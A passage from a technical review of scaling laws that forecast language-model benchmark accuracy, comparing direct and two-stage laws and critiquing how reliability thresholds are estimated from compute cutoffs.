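The standard deviation of the linear law's errors is larger than their mean, which suggests that one or two bad results account for much of the average. The logistic law's errors are more even, but it still does about three times worse than the power law. On Apple's data, the direct law seems the better choice for short extrapolations on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues also repeated the comparison at other cutoffs and found the two-stage laws less stable.

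Their explanation is that a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted score. But both two-stage laws also have a lower average R² than both direct laws, although they write that the two-stage laws often fit the small runs better. Part of the problem may be that the two-stage curves fit the small runs less well to begin with.

### The model ladder

The strongest case for predicting scores in two stages comes from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a ladder of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the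 whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the extrapolation ratio was about 80 for the smaller target and 200 for the larger, compared with 6.7 in Apple's test. The targets were also trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, far more than any ladder model.

The first stage predicts the loss per byte on the correct answers, with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss. Bhagia and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each run to reduce noise. The second stage converts this loss to accuracy with a logistic curve, which they fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints taken after the first tenth of each run. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible on tests where the small models do badly.

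For HellaSwag, the published constants give the 7-billion-parameter target a loss of about 0.65. The second stage is

Acc = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

and converts that loss to an accuracy of about 86%. The study's forecast missed the true score by 1.2 points.

The next table gives relative errors for eight multiple-choice tests. The second column shows the error in the predicted loss, and the third shows the error in the accuracy predicted from the true loss. The last two columns give the error of the complete forecast.

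| Test | Loss (7B) | Accuracy from true loss (7B) | Complete forecast (7B) | Complete forecast (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
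| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On four of the tests, the forecasts were within about two points of the true score for both targets. The average miss was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Six of the eight forecasts for each target would fall within Apple's 10% limit, at far higher extrapolation ratios than Apple tried. Bhagia and colleagues left out Winogrande and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because results on both were noisy, so the set somewhat favours predictable tests.

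The worst errors came on tests whose scores fluctuated most between checkpoints. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, while MMLU has about 14,000. The second-stage error is the error that remains when the true loss is known. Across ten tests, including the two that the team left out, this error for the 7-billion-parameter target had a correlation of 0.82 with fluctuation in the loss of the largest ladder model. A developer could measure that fluctuation before the large run, but it is a weaker guide to the error in the complete forecast. BoolQ had the second-largest fluctuation in loss, yet its complete forecast was off by only 1.8%.

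Ladders trained with less compute generally gave less accurate predictions. The error on MMLU was 1.3% with the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, and about 12% with ladder runs that added up to only 0.1% of it. Errors on the two ARC tests fell slightly with less compute, probably by chance given how noisy those tests are. Adding bigger models to the ladder reduced errors more than training the existing sizes for longer. Forecasts from the same ladder were worse overall for a third target, with 32 billion parameters and an extrapolation ratio of almost 600, though errors on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within three points.

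### Whether errors compound

The ladder results make it possible to test Apple's explanation, because they separate the error of each stage. For small errors, the relative error of the complete forecast is roughly

e ≈ e₂ + s·e₁

Here e₁ is the relative error in the loss, e₂ is the error of the second stage given the true loss, and s is the percentage change in accuracy for a 1% change in loss. s is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises.

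On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two stages compounded. With the published constants, a 1% error in loss changes the predicted accuracy by roughly 1.4%. The loss forecast was 7% too high, which by itself would lower the predicted accuracy by about 10%. The second stage added a 7.6% error in the same direction, and the complete forecast was 16.9% too low.

CommonsenseQA has a much flatter curve, on which a 1% error in loss changes accuracy by only about 0.4%. For the smaller target, the loss forecast was off by 11.7%, but the final forecast was off by 4.2%. On Social IQa and PIQA, the errors of the two stages had opposite signs and partly cancelled, so the final forecast was better than either stage alone. Errors can therefore compound, especially where the curve is steep, but a second stage doesn't always make a forecast worse.

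The choice of loss strongly affects the forecast. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, since accuracy depends on them, as Schaeffer et al. had pointed out. When given its true value, this loss predicted accuracy better on average than the loss on the correct answers. But its values fall in a very narrow range, so a small change in loss can mean a large change in accuracy. On PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 takes a model from guessing to 83% accuracy. For the larger target model, an error of 0.6% in this loss became an error of 2.9% in accuracy, and on MMLU the complete forecast was off by 20%.

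Ordinary loss on web text, which is unrelated to any benchmark, predicted scores surprisingly well. For the smaller target, using it instead of the loss on the correct answers cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% and the average error over the eight tests from 3.8 points to 2.0. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on the correct answers because web-text loss did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two tests with the most questions.

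These results conflict with a step in Apple's argument. Krajewski and colleagues compared several losses, found that all of them tracked accuracy closely (R² above 0.95), and concluded that the choice of loss hardly affects the forecast. They then tested two-stage laws with only one of those losses. In the ladder study, losses that tracked accuracy well among the small models gave very different forecasts for the large ones, so a different loss might have changed Apple's result too.

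Bhagia and colleagues also tested the direct approach and found it much worse, with an average error above 30 points. But their direct law merged the two-stage law into a single formula with seven constants, and they could fit it only to the 16 final checkpoints. On CommonsenseQA, the fit was so poor that model size had no effect on the predicted score. Even so, the merged law did worse than the two-stage law on only four of the eight tests. Its failure is not evidence against Apple's law, which has two constants and a fixed token-to-parameter ratio.

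Each team rejected the other's approach after testing a version that its supporters would not have chosen. Apple's direct law has the better record for short extrapolations at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, while the two-stage law has done better, though only on some tests, for long extrapolations and for models with unusually large amounts of training data. A fair comparison would fit the best version of each law to the same small runs and predict the same score at much higher compute.

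Neither approach helps on tasks where progress is irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work relating accuracy to loss and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18.

### Using scores from partway through training

When small models score at chance on a benchmark, a developer can fit the formula to checkpoints from the early part of the large run instead. Bhagia and colleagues did this for MMLU in its usual format, where the model is shown all the options and answers with a letter, because models as small as those in their ladder score at chance in that format. They fitted the second stage to the target models' own checkpoints, and their predictions came within half a point of the final scores. This took a lot of compute, because the checkpoints came from as far as halfway through the smaller target's training and a quarter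 of the way through the larger one's.

Two 2026 papers use such partial results to forecast later accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* predicts accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints of up to 80,000 steps, which take about 18 times less compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that continues a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it worked on model families absent from its training data. The drawback is that it has no constants to inspect when a forecast looks wrong.

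Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, keep an explicit formula and add the fraction of training completed, x:

M(x) = M₀ + Φ(x)(g − M₀)

M is the loss or benchmark score, g is an ordinary scaling law for its value at the end of training, and M₀ is a fitted offset. Φ describes the shape of the training curve and equals 1 at the end. If a model's final loss is 1.0 above the offset and Φ is 1.2 at the halfway point, the loss halfway through is 1.2 above the offset. The central finding is that models of different sizes share the same Φ if the developer keeps the token-to-parameter ratio fixed and adjusts the training settings to the length of the run. Every checkpoint of every small run then helps determine the constants.

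Bu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters and predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the larger model takes only about three times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit. They also apply the formula to benchmark scores such as HellaSwag accuracy. The shape of Φ depends strongly on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, so a curve from one schedule doesn't apply to another.

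Extra checkpoints are no help if a small model's score is at chance throughout training. For that case, van Adrichem and colleagues add a different input, the amount of help H that a model gets with each question:

Acc = max(F, L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))))

F is the floor, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve (L is not a loss here). Without help, and with limits of 0 and 1, the formula is an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, which is the direct law used for comparison. Help can mean showing the model part of a worked solution. When shown half the words of the solution, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7% on GSM8K, while scores without help stay near zero until 10²² FLOPs.

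The researchers fit the formula to scores at all levels of help, then set H to zero to forecast the ordinary score. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for the direct law. Their best forecast for Delphi used models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model and came within 3 points. In that forecast, a stronger model with access to the solutions helped the small models by influencing each token they produced.

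## How the threshold is estimated

Researchers can find a reliability threshold only after the larger models have been trained. They hide those models' scores, forecast them from small runs of increasing size, and see when the forecasts become good enough. Krajewski and colleagues do this in a short appendix. Their procedure is easy to repeat, but raising the cutoff for the small runs also brings those runs closer in size to the models they predict. The result therefore can't show whether the forecasts worked because the small runs were larger or because the gap to the larger models was smaller.

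### The procedure

The appendix describes these steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, T.
2. Fit a scaling law to the runs below T.
3. Predict the benchmark scores of the runs above T and average the relative errors.
4. Record a success if this average, the MRE, is below 10%, and a failure otherwise.
5. Repeat with other cutoffs between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²² FLOPs.
6. Fit a logistic regression to the successes and failures, and read off the cutoff at which the estimated probability of success passes 50%.

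Krajewski and colleagues apply this to all four formulas from the previous section. Their main test uses a cutoff of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is within the range of the sweep. At that cutoff, the power law succeeds on eleven of the twelve benchmarks and the broken law on ten.

Logistic regression turns a series of successes and failures into a smooth success curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ T)))

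P is the probability of success at cutoff T. The regression finds the constants b₀ and b₁ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. P is 50% where b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ T equals zero, and b₁ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, b₀ is −63 and b₁ is 3, so the 50% point is at log₁₀ T = 63/3 = 21, or 10²¹ FLOPs. The probability of success is 5% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 81% at 3 × 10²¹ and 95% at 10²². The 90% point is where b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ T = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, which gives log₁₀ T = (63 + 2.197)/3 = 21.73, or about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

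The distance between the two points depends only on b₁. The 90% point is at 1.7 times the compute of the 50% point when b₁ is 10, and at 157 times when b₁ is 1. The Apple appendix singles out the 50% point, where a forecast is as likely to fail as to succeed. Few developers would commit to a large training run on those odds, and they can't work out from the 50% point alone how much more compute they need to improve them.

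### One threshold per formula or per benchmark

According to the appendix, the power law is the most resilient formula, followed closely by the broken law, and the two-stage laws need a much higher cutoff to forecast reliably. The estimated thresholds appear only as dashed lines on a graph, with no values in the text. In another graph, which plots errors against the cutoff, the direct laws' errors stay low over a wide range of cutoffs, while the two-stage laws' errors are higher and depend more on the cutoff.

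These results compare formulas, but Krajewski and colleagues cite the two graphs to support their claim that thresholds are specific to each task. In the main text, they say they look for the minimum cutoff "for each benchmark and scaling law". In the appendix, however, they describe the regression as estimating a threshold for each "model", meaning each formula, and they don't name a benchmark when they discuss the results. Separate graphs show the direct laws' errors for each benchmark, but not the probability of success. The appendix's wording therefore suggests that they pooled the benchmarks and fitted one success curve per formula, though they never say so outright.

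If the benchmarks are pooled, P is the share of benchmarks on which a formula succeeds. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, that share is 92% for the power law and 83% for the broken law. The 50% point of a pooled curve may not match the threshold of any benchmark. Suppose forecasts for six benchmarks start to work at 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecasts for the other six at 10²². Half of the forecasts succeed at every cutoff in between, so the fitted 50% point will be near 10²¹, although no forecast starts to work there. The curve also rises gradually, even though each benchmark has a sharp threshold.

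The main test gives better evidence that thresholds differ by task. The same cutoff was high enough for the power law to meet Apple's criterion on SciQ but too low on LBPP. This is only one cutoff, though, and the LBPP result depends on the fitting method, as the previous section described.

The paper also gives reason to doubt that most benchmarks have a visible threshold. In the main text, Krajewski and colleagues report that the power law's absolute error stays relatively low at every cutoff on most benchmarks. If its relative error also stays below 10%, the power law never fails on those benchmarks within the sweep, which would show only that any threshold they have is below 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The claim that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a threshold would then apply mainly to the harder benchmarks and the two-stage laws.

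### What else changes with the cutoff

The next table shows how many runs in Apple's published list used about 20 tokens per parameter and at least 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the lower limit in the main test.

| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Runs below the cutoff | Runs above the cutoff | Largest run divided by cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 16 | 34 | 628 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 28 | 22 | 63 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 40 | 10 | 6.3 |
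| 2 × 10²² | 44 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 3 × 10²² | 46 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10²² | 50 | 0 | – |

As the cutoff rises from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the extrapolation to the largest run shrinks from a factor of about 630 to about 6. Shorter extrapolations are easier, so the success rate would probably rise even if larger runs were no more informative than smaller ones.

This effect alone can produce a threshold. In the earlier example, with a slope error of 0.05, the forecast for a model with a true score of 50% stayed within the 10% limit up to an extrapolation ratio of about 17. If the fits at every cutoff had this slope error and the largest run scored 50%, forecasts would fail at cutoffs below about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and succeed above, although nothing happens to the models at that point. If the largest run had used ten times as much compute and still scored 50%, the apparent threshold would be ten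 times as high.

Adding the extrapolation ratio r to the regression doesn't solve the problem. The exponent would then contain b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ T + b₂ log₁₀ r. But with a single largest run of compute C_max, r is C_max/T, and the sum becomes

(b₀ + b₂ log₁₀ C_max) + (b₁ − b₂) log₁₀ T

The data determine only the difference b₁ − b₂. In the invented case, the slope of 3 could mean that success depends entirely on the level of compute (b₁ = 3, b₂ = 0) or entirely on distance (b₁ = 0, b₂ = −3).

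A developer needs to know whether success depends on the level of compute in the small runs or on their distance from the target, because the same success curve gives different probabilities in the two cases. Suppose the developer has small runs of up to 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs and wants to forecast a model with 100 times as much compute. If only the level matters, the probability of success is 90%. If only distance matters, and the largest run in the sweep was Apple's, the probability is 50% at a compute ratio of 38 and 22% at a ratio of 100.

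The set of models to predict also changes with the cutoff. At a cutoff of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, half of the held-out runs used less than about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 28 times the cutoff. The average error could therefore be below 10% even if the error on the biggest models is large. As the cutoff rises, the weaker models leave the held-out set, which makes a relative error limit easier to meet. Based on the fitted constants, as reinterpreted in the previous section, a model trained with 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs scores about 12% on GSM8K and the largest model about 62%, so an equal error in percentage points is about five times as large in relative terms for the smaller model.

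Raising the cutoff also gives the fit more data. Between cutoffs of 6 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the number of runs grows from 16 to 40, and the range of compute they cover grows from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2,000. If the runs were evenly spaced and equally noisy, this would make the estimated slope about four times as precise. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), a study of scaling laws for loss, found that larger models are typically more useful for a fit when all else is equal, but that the lower variance from training more small models can outweigh this. A sweep that adds larger runs without removing any small ones can't separate the benefit of larger models from the benefit of more models.

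For difficult benchmarks, the lowest compute cutoffs leave too few runs to fit the power law. The fit uses only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, and by the same constants, Apple's models reach 5% on GSM8K at about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The second listed run above that level used 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Fitting a line requires at least two points, so the power law probably gives no GSM8K forecast to test over roughly the first quarter of the sweep, measured on a logarithmic scale. The appendix doesn't explain how the analysis treats such cases. If they count as failures, the estimated threshold partly reflects the signal floor and the choice of filter. If they are left out, the regression has fewer failures, and perhaps none.

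### Too few independent outcomes

The outcome of a sweep can change only when a run moves from one side of the cutoff to the other. The Apple runs in the table have 32 different amounts of compute above 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so at most 32 distinct splits leave any runs to predict. Trying 300 cutoffs instead of 30 would mostly repeat the same results.

Even the distinct outcomes are closely related. For example, raising the cutoff from 6 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs moves one run into the fit but leaves the other 40 fitted runs and the nine runs left to predict unchanged. Ordinary logistic regression treats the outcomes as independent, so it will make the success curve look more certain than it is.

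The three runs at 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs have an unusually large influence on the estimated threshold because they are in every held-out set. They are three of the ten held-out runs at a cutoff of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and three of the four at 3 × 10²². If they score higher than models trained with that much compute usually do, the errors at all cutoffs will shift together, and the estimated threshold will change too.

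The sweep extends to a cutoff of 5 × 10²² FLOPs, but the largest listed run used 3.77 × 10²², so higher cutoffs leave no models to predict. Between 2 × 10²² FLOPs and the largest run, the forecasts cover at most six models and extrapolate by less than a factor of two in compute. If these easy forecasts succeed, they still push the fitted curve towards 100% at high cutoffs.

Logistic regression also cannot give a unique threshold when every failure occurs at a lower cutoff than every success. Suppose a formula fails at cutoffs of 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, and succeeds at 3 × 10²¹ and 10²². A curve with its 50% point at 1.7 × 10²¹ and b₁ at 3 gives these five outcomes a combined probability of 36%. Raising b₁ to 10 increases this to 84%, and raising it to 30 gives 99.8%. The fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so no value of b₁ is best. In the limit, any 50% point between the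 last failure and the first success fits equally well.

Some software avoids an infinite slope by penalising large values of b₁, but the slope then depends on the size of the penalty, so a 90% point calculated from it would be meaningless. For data like these, a researcher can report the highest cutoff that failed and the lowest that succeeded, which here places the threshold between 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If every outcome is a success, there is no 50% point either, and the lowest cutoff tested is only an upper limit for the threshold.

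A more basic problem is that the fitted probability does not measure how often a newly trained set of small models would give a good forecast, which is what a developer wants to know. With one set of training runs and a fixed fitting method, a given cutoff either succeeds or fails, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer. The fitted probability therefore describes how outcomes vary across neighbouring cutoffs, or across benchmarks if they are pooled.

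Training the whole set again with different seeds would directly show how often the forecast succeeds at a given cutoff, but it would take a great deal of compute. The bootstrap, which Krajewski and colleagues suggest for putting intervals around predictions, takes less. The researcher draws a random sample from the runs below the cutoff, allowing repeats, fits the law to this sample and checks the forecast. After a thousand repetitions, the share of forecasts that succeeded estimates the probability of success at that one cutoff, without a logistic curve. This estimate covers only the uncertainty from the small runs, because the held-out models stay the same each time.

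### Separating level from distance

The simplest way to test whether the level of compute matters is to keep the extrapolation ratio fixed. For a ratio of six, a researcher would use runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the scores of models trained with about 6 × 10²⁰, then runs of up to 10²¹ to predict those trained with about 6 × 10²¹, and so on. If predictions still succeed more often at higher cutoffs, shorter extrapolation can't be the reason.

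To rule out the other explanations, each fit should use the same number of runs, spread over an equally wide range of compute, such as ten runs from the tenfold range just below each cutoff. The models being predicted would still score higher at each step, which makes a relative error limit easier to meet, so checking the absolute errors would also help.

A fixed ratio limits how high the cutoff can go. With Apple's largest run as the final target, a ratio of six allows cutoffs of up to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A ratio of 100, which is closer to what many developers want, allows cutoffs only up to 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At that cutoff, the power law for GSM8K would be fitted to about two usable runs.

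The opposite design keeps the small runs fixed and uses them to predict models at increasing extrapolation ratios, so any change in the error comes from the targets. Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder comes close to this design, and its forecasts generally got worse as the ratio rose from about 80 to almost 600. Extrapolating further therefore seems to increase the error, although the targets also differed in how much data they were trained on per parameter.

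Fixing the target keeps the held-out set the same, but raising the compute cutoff still reduces the extrapolation ratio, so compute level and extrapolation distance change together. The results can still be informative when the error doesn't fall. In the Delphi forecasts for GSM8K described earlier, cutting the ratio from 1,000 to 10 reduced the error by only one point, probably because almost all of the added models were still below the signal floor. On a task this difficult, the level of compute matters as well as the ratio.

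A grid of cutoffs and targets can measure both effects. The next table shows three cells of this kind of grid. In the fourth column, a forecast succeeds if the small runs reach 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. In the last column, it succeeds if the extrapolation ratio is 17 or less.

| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Target (FLOPs) | Ratio | If only level matters | If only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 6.3 | Failure | Success |
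| 6 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²² | 63 | Failure | Failure |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²² | 6.3 | Success | Success |

Only a low cutoff combined with a nearby target separates the two explanations. Apple's sweep doesn't isolate that case, because at a cutoff of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs it averages the errors on nearby and distant models. With results for the whole grid of cutoffs and targets, a researcher could estimate b₁ and b₂ separately, and a developer could look up the probability of success for a given set of small runs and target.

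This analysis would need no new training, because the Apple team released the losses and benchmark results of all its models. The runs at about 20 tokens per parameter are closely spaced from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs. Two of them used 3.3 × 10²¹ and 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs and could serve as the nearby targets in the table.

Fitting the errors in the grid directly would also work better than fitting successes and failures. The logistic regression counts forecasts that miss by 0.6% and 9.9% as successes, but one that misses by 10.1% as a failure. A regression of the logarithm of the error on log₁₀ T and log₁₀ r would use the size of each error and avoid the problem of outcomes that separate too cleanly. The researcher could then use a single fit to find the threshold for any error limit.

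### When the fitted constants settle

Another way to check whether small runs are large enough is to refit the scaling law as larger runs are added and see how much its constants change. If they change considerably with each new run, extrapolating from them is risky. Once they stop changing, the small runs may have reached the range in which the formula holds.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* applies this test to eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It uses eight checkpoints per model, except for some it excludes as abnormal. The checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute. The target is the fully trained largest model, at 2.16 × 10²² FLOPs. The study records the forecast errors and compares the constants fitted under each compute cap with those fitted to all the data.

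One of the laws tested, the Apple power law with a ceiling, has three constants. On GSM8K, these were unstable at lower caps and approached their final values once the cap reached roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the target. With 10,000 attempts per problem, forecasts were reliable only up to an extrapolation ratio of roughly 30, compared with 100 for fewer attempts.

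This backtest measures relative error in −ln Q, where Q is the share of problems solved, so its errors are not directly comparable with Apple's 10% limit. The error for one or 100 attempts levelled off at about 10%. If the true share is 50%, a 10% error in −ln Q changes the predicted share by about 7% of its value. If the true share is 5%, the same error makes the prediction either 26% too low or 35% too high. A forecast that counts as reliable in this study could therefore fail Apple's test by a wide margin.

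The same backtest shows that stable constants don't guarantee better forecasts. Another law in the study predicts the share of problems solved from the probability that a model gives to correct reference solutions. Its constants settled when the cap was about five orders of magnitude below the target, a far lower cap than the compute law needed. Yet its forecasts were only slightly better than the compute law's with few attempts per problem, and slightly worse with many. It also takes the target model's own probabilities as input, so a developer would have to predict those before the large run.

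Nor do unstable constants always make a forecast bad. Take the law that adds A/N^α and B/D^β, and suppose that every model has 20 tokens per parameter and that the two exponents are equal. The sum is then

(A + B/20^α)/N^α

Many pairs of A and B give the same total, so their values could vary considerably between fits without affecting forecasts at that ratio. But this variation would affect forecasts for a model trained with 200 tokens per parameter.

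The point at which constants settle also differs between benchmarks and between constants in the same formula. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* finds that the exponent for model size was stable over three orders of magnitude of compute, but the exponent for training tokens over only one. The exponent in the law based on reference solutions was stable over two orders of magnitude, compared with about five on GSM8K. The study leaves open whether the difficulty of the task, its distance from the training data or something else explains the difference. It covers one model family and 128 problems per benchmark. Because it predicts only one target model, it can't show whether the constants settle at a certain amount of compute or at a certain distance from the target. Predicting a smaller Pythia model as well would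 help to distinguish the two.

Unlike Apple's method, watching the constants is something a developer can do before training anything large. But the constants may seem to settle simply because successive fits share most of their data. Fitting the law separately to ranges of compute that don't overlap avoids this. The Apple runs can be split into three such ranges: below 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²⁰, and from 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹. Each range has at least 12 runs before those with scores near chance are filtered out.

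Such a check is weak when scores are noisy. With the sampling error calculated earlier for HumanEval, a slope fitted to 12 runs over a tenfold range of compute has a standard error of about 0.05. Two such slopes would have to differ by about 0.15 for the developer to distinguish the difference from noise. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a slope of only about 0.18 for HumanEval, so the slope could nearly double from one range to the next without the developer detecting it.

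## What moves the threshold

A reliability threshold holds only for a particular task, training data mix and training method. Changing the task or the data can move it by more than a factor of ten, and some tasks may have no threshold. Few studies have estimated the threshold itself, so most of the evidence concerns the signal floor and the shape of scaling curves.

### When scores rise above chance

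An ordinary direct law can't learn from scores that look like guessing, so its threshold on a task can't be lower than the signal floor. The fitted constants from Krajewski and colleagues, as reinterpreted earlier, show how much compute a model needs to reach the mark set by their filter, 5 points above chance:

C = (A/(−ln q))^(1/α)

Here q is the chance-corrected score at the mark. For GSM8K, q is 0.05, ln A is 18.63 and α is 0.373, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The last column below shows how many of the 40 runs available for the main test the fitted curve places above the mark.

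| Benchmark | FLOPs needed to pass the mark | Usable runs |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 36 |
| HumanEval | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 27 |
| TriviaQA | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 27 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |
| WebQS | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 24 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 21 |
| GSM8K | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 16 |
| LBPP | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 6 |
| LBPP, with a 2-point mark | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 16 |

On the other four benchmarks (ARC-Easy, PIQA, SciQ and LAMBADA), the threshold is below 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so all 40 runs are usable. LBPP needs over 2,000 times as much compute as any of these.

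Krajewski and colleagues relaxed the filter for LBPP to 2 points above chance because even their largest models did poorly on it. This lowers the floor by a factor of about seven and adds ten runs to the fit, but scores that low are noisy. For the broken law, they used every run above chance, because low scores help locate the bottom of that curve. Two analyses of the same models could therefore report different thresholds only because they filter the runs differently.

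A benchmark with a low signal floor can still have a high reliability threshold. By the fitted curve, raising GSM8K scores from 5% to 50% takes about 50 times more compute. HumanEval scores reach 5% with a ninth of the compute required for GSM8K, but then take over 4,000 times more to reach 50%. Developers have to estimate this shallow slope from only 164 problems, so reliable forecasts may require runs far above the floor.

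### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web-based datasets. Their main results use only the 17 of 46 available tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. The longest training run at that size used about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the filter selects tasks on which models can score well above chance with no more compute than that.

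The filter can also admit tasks by luck. One of the 17 tasks has only 32 four-option questions, and a model that guesses will score at least 10 points above chance about one time in twelve. Gadre and colleagues trained 24 models of the size used for the filter, and a task passed if any one of them scored that high.

They used a two-stage law, whose second stage converts the loss L to the share of wrong answers:

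Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from six small runs. The target was a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, at an extrapolation ratio of about 24. The table gives relative errors in the predicted share of wrong answers.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks | Average, without the largest small run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
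| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% | 10.64% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% | 15.79% |

These errors aren't directly comparable with Apple's, which are relative to the share of correct answers, but they are still large. If the model got 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, an 80% error would put the forecast off by 24 percentage points.

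HellaSwag is one of the more predictable tests in other studies, so the small runs are a likely cause. Four of the six used less than the 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs that Apple's models needed to score 5 points above chance. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data, but it suggests that only two runs were informative for fitting the formula's three constants.

When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest small run, the forecasts of the average got worse for all three datasets. A threshold would produce this result, but the extrapolation ratio also rose from about 24 to 280. But eight of the twelve single-task forecasts got better, including the one for HellaSwag with RefinedWeb, whose error fell from 82% to 6.5%. With so few runs, adding or removing one can change a single-task forecast drastically in either direction.

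An average score across tasks is easier to predict than a score on one task, partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. The forecast can also look accurate because scores on some tasks barely change between models. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong on 17 tasks, and the forecast misses by 4 points, a relative error of 10%. Adding 29 tasks on which every model gets 70% wrong reduces the relative error of the average to 2.5%, though the forecast is no better on the original 17. Gadre and colleagues report an error below 3% for the average of all 46 tasks, including many on which their models scored close to chance.

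Krajewski and colleagues also averaged ten of their benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and LBPP. The power law predicted the average of the larger runs with a relative error of 2.1%, compared with a mean of 3.3% when it predicted the ten separately. But they excluded any model that scored less than 5 points above chance on even one of the ten. Winogrande needs the most compute to reach that margin, about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so that is the minimum for the whole average.

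A single benchmark can also be an average of dissimilar parts. In the Apple results, accuracy on MMLU's sociology questions tracked accuracy on the whole test with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for abstract algebra and 0.24 for questions on global facts. Forecasts of the total score may therefore become reliable with much less compute than forecasts for a single subject.

### The training data

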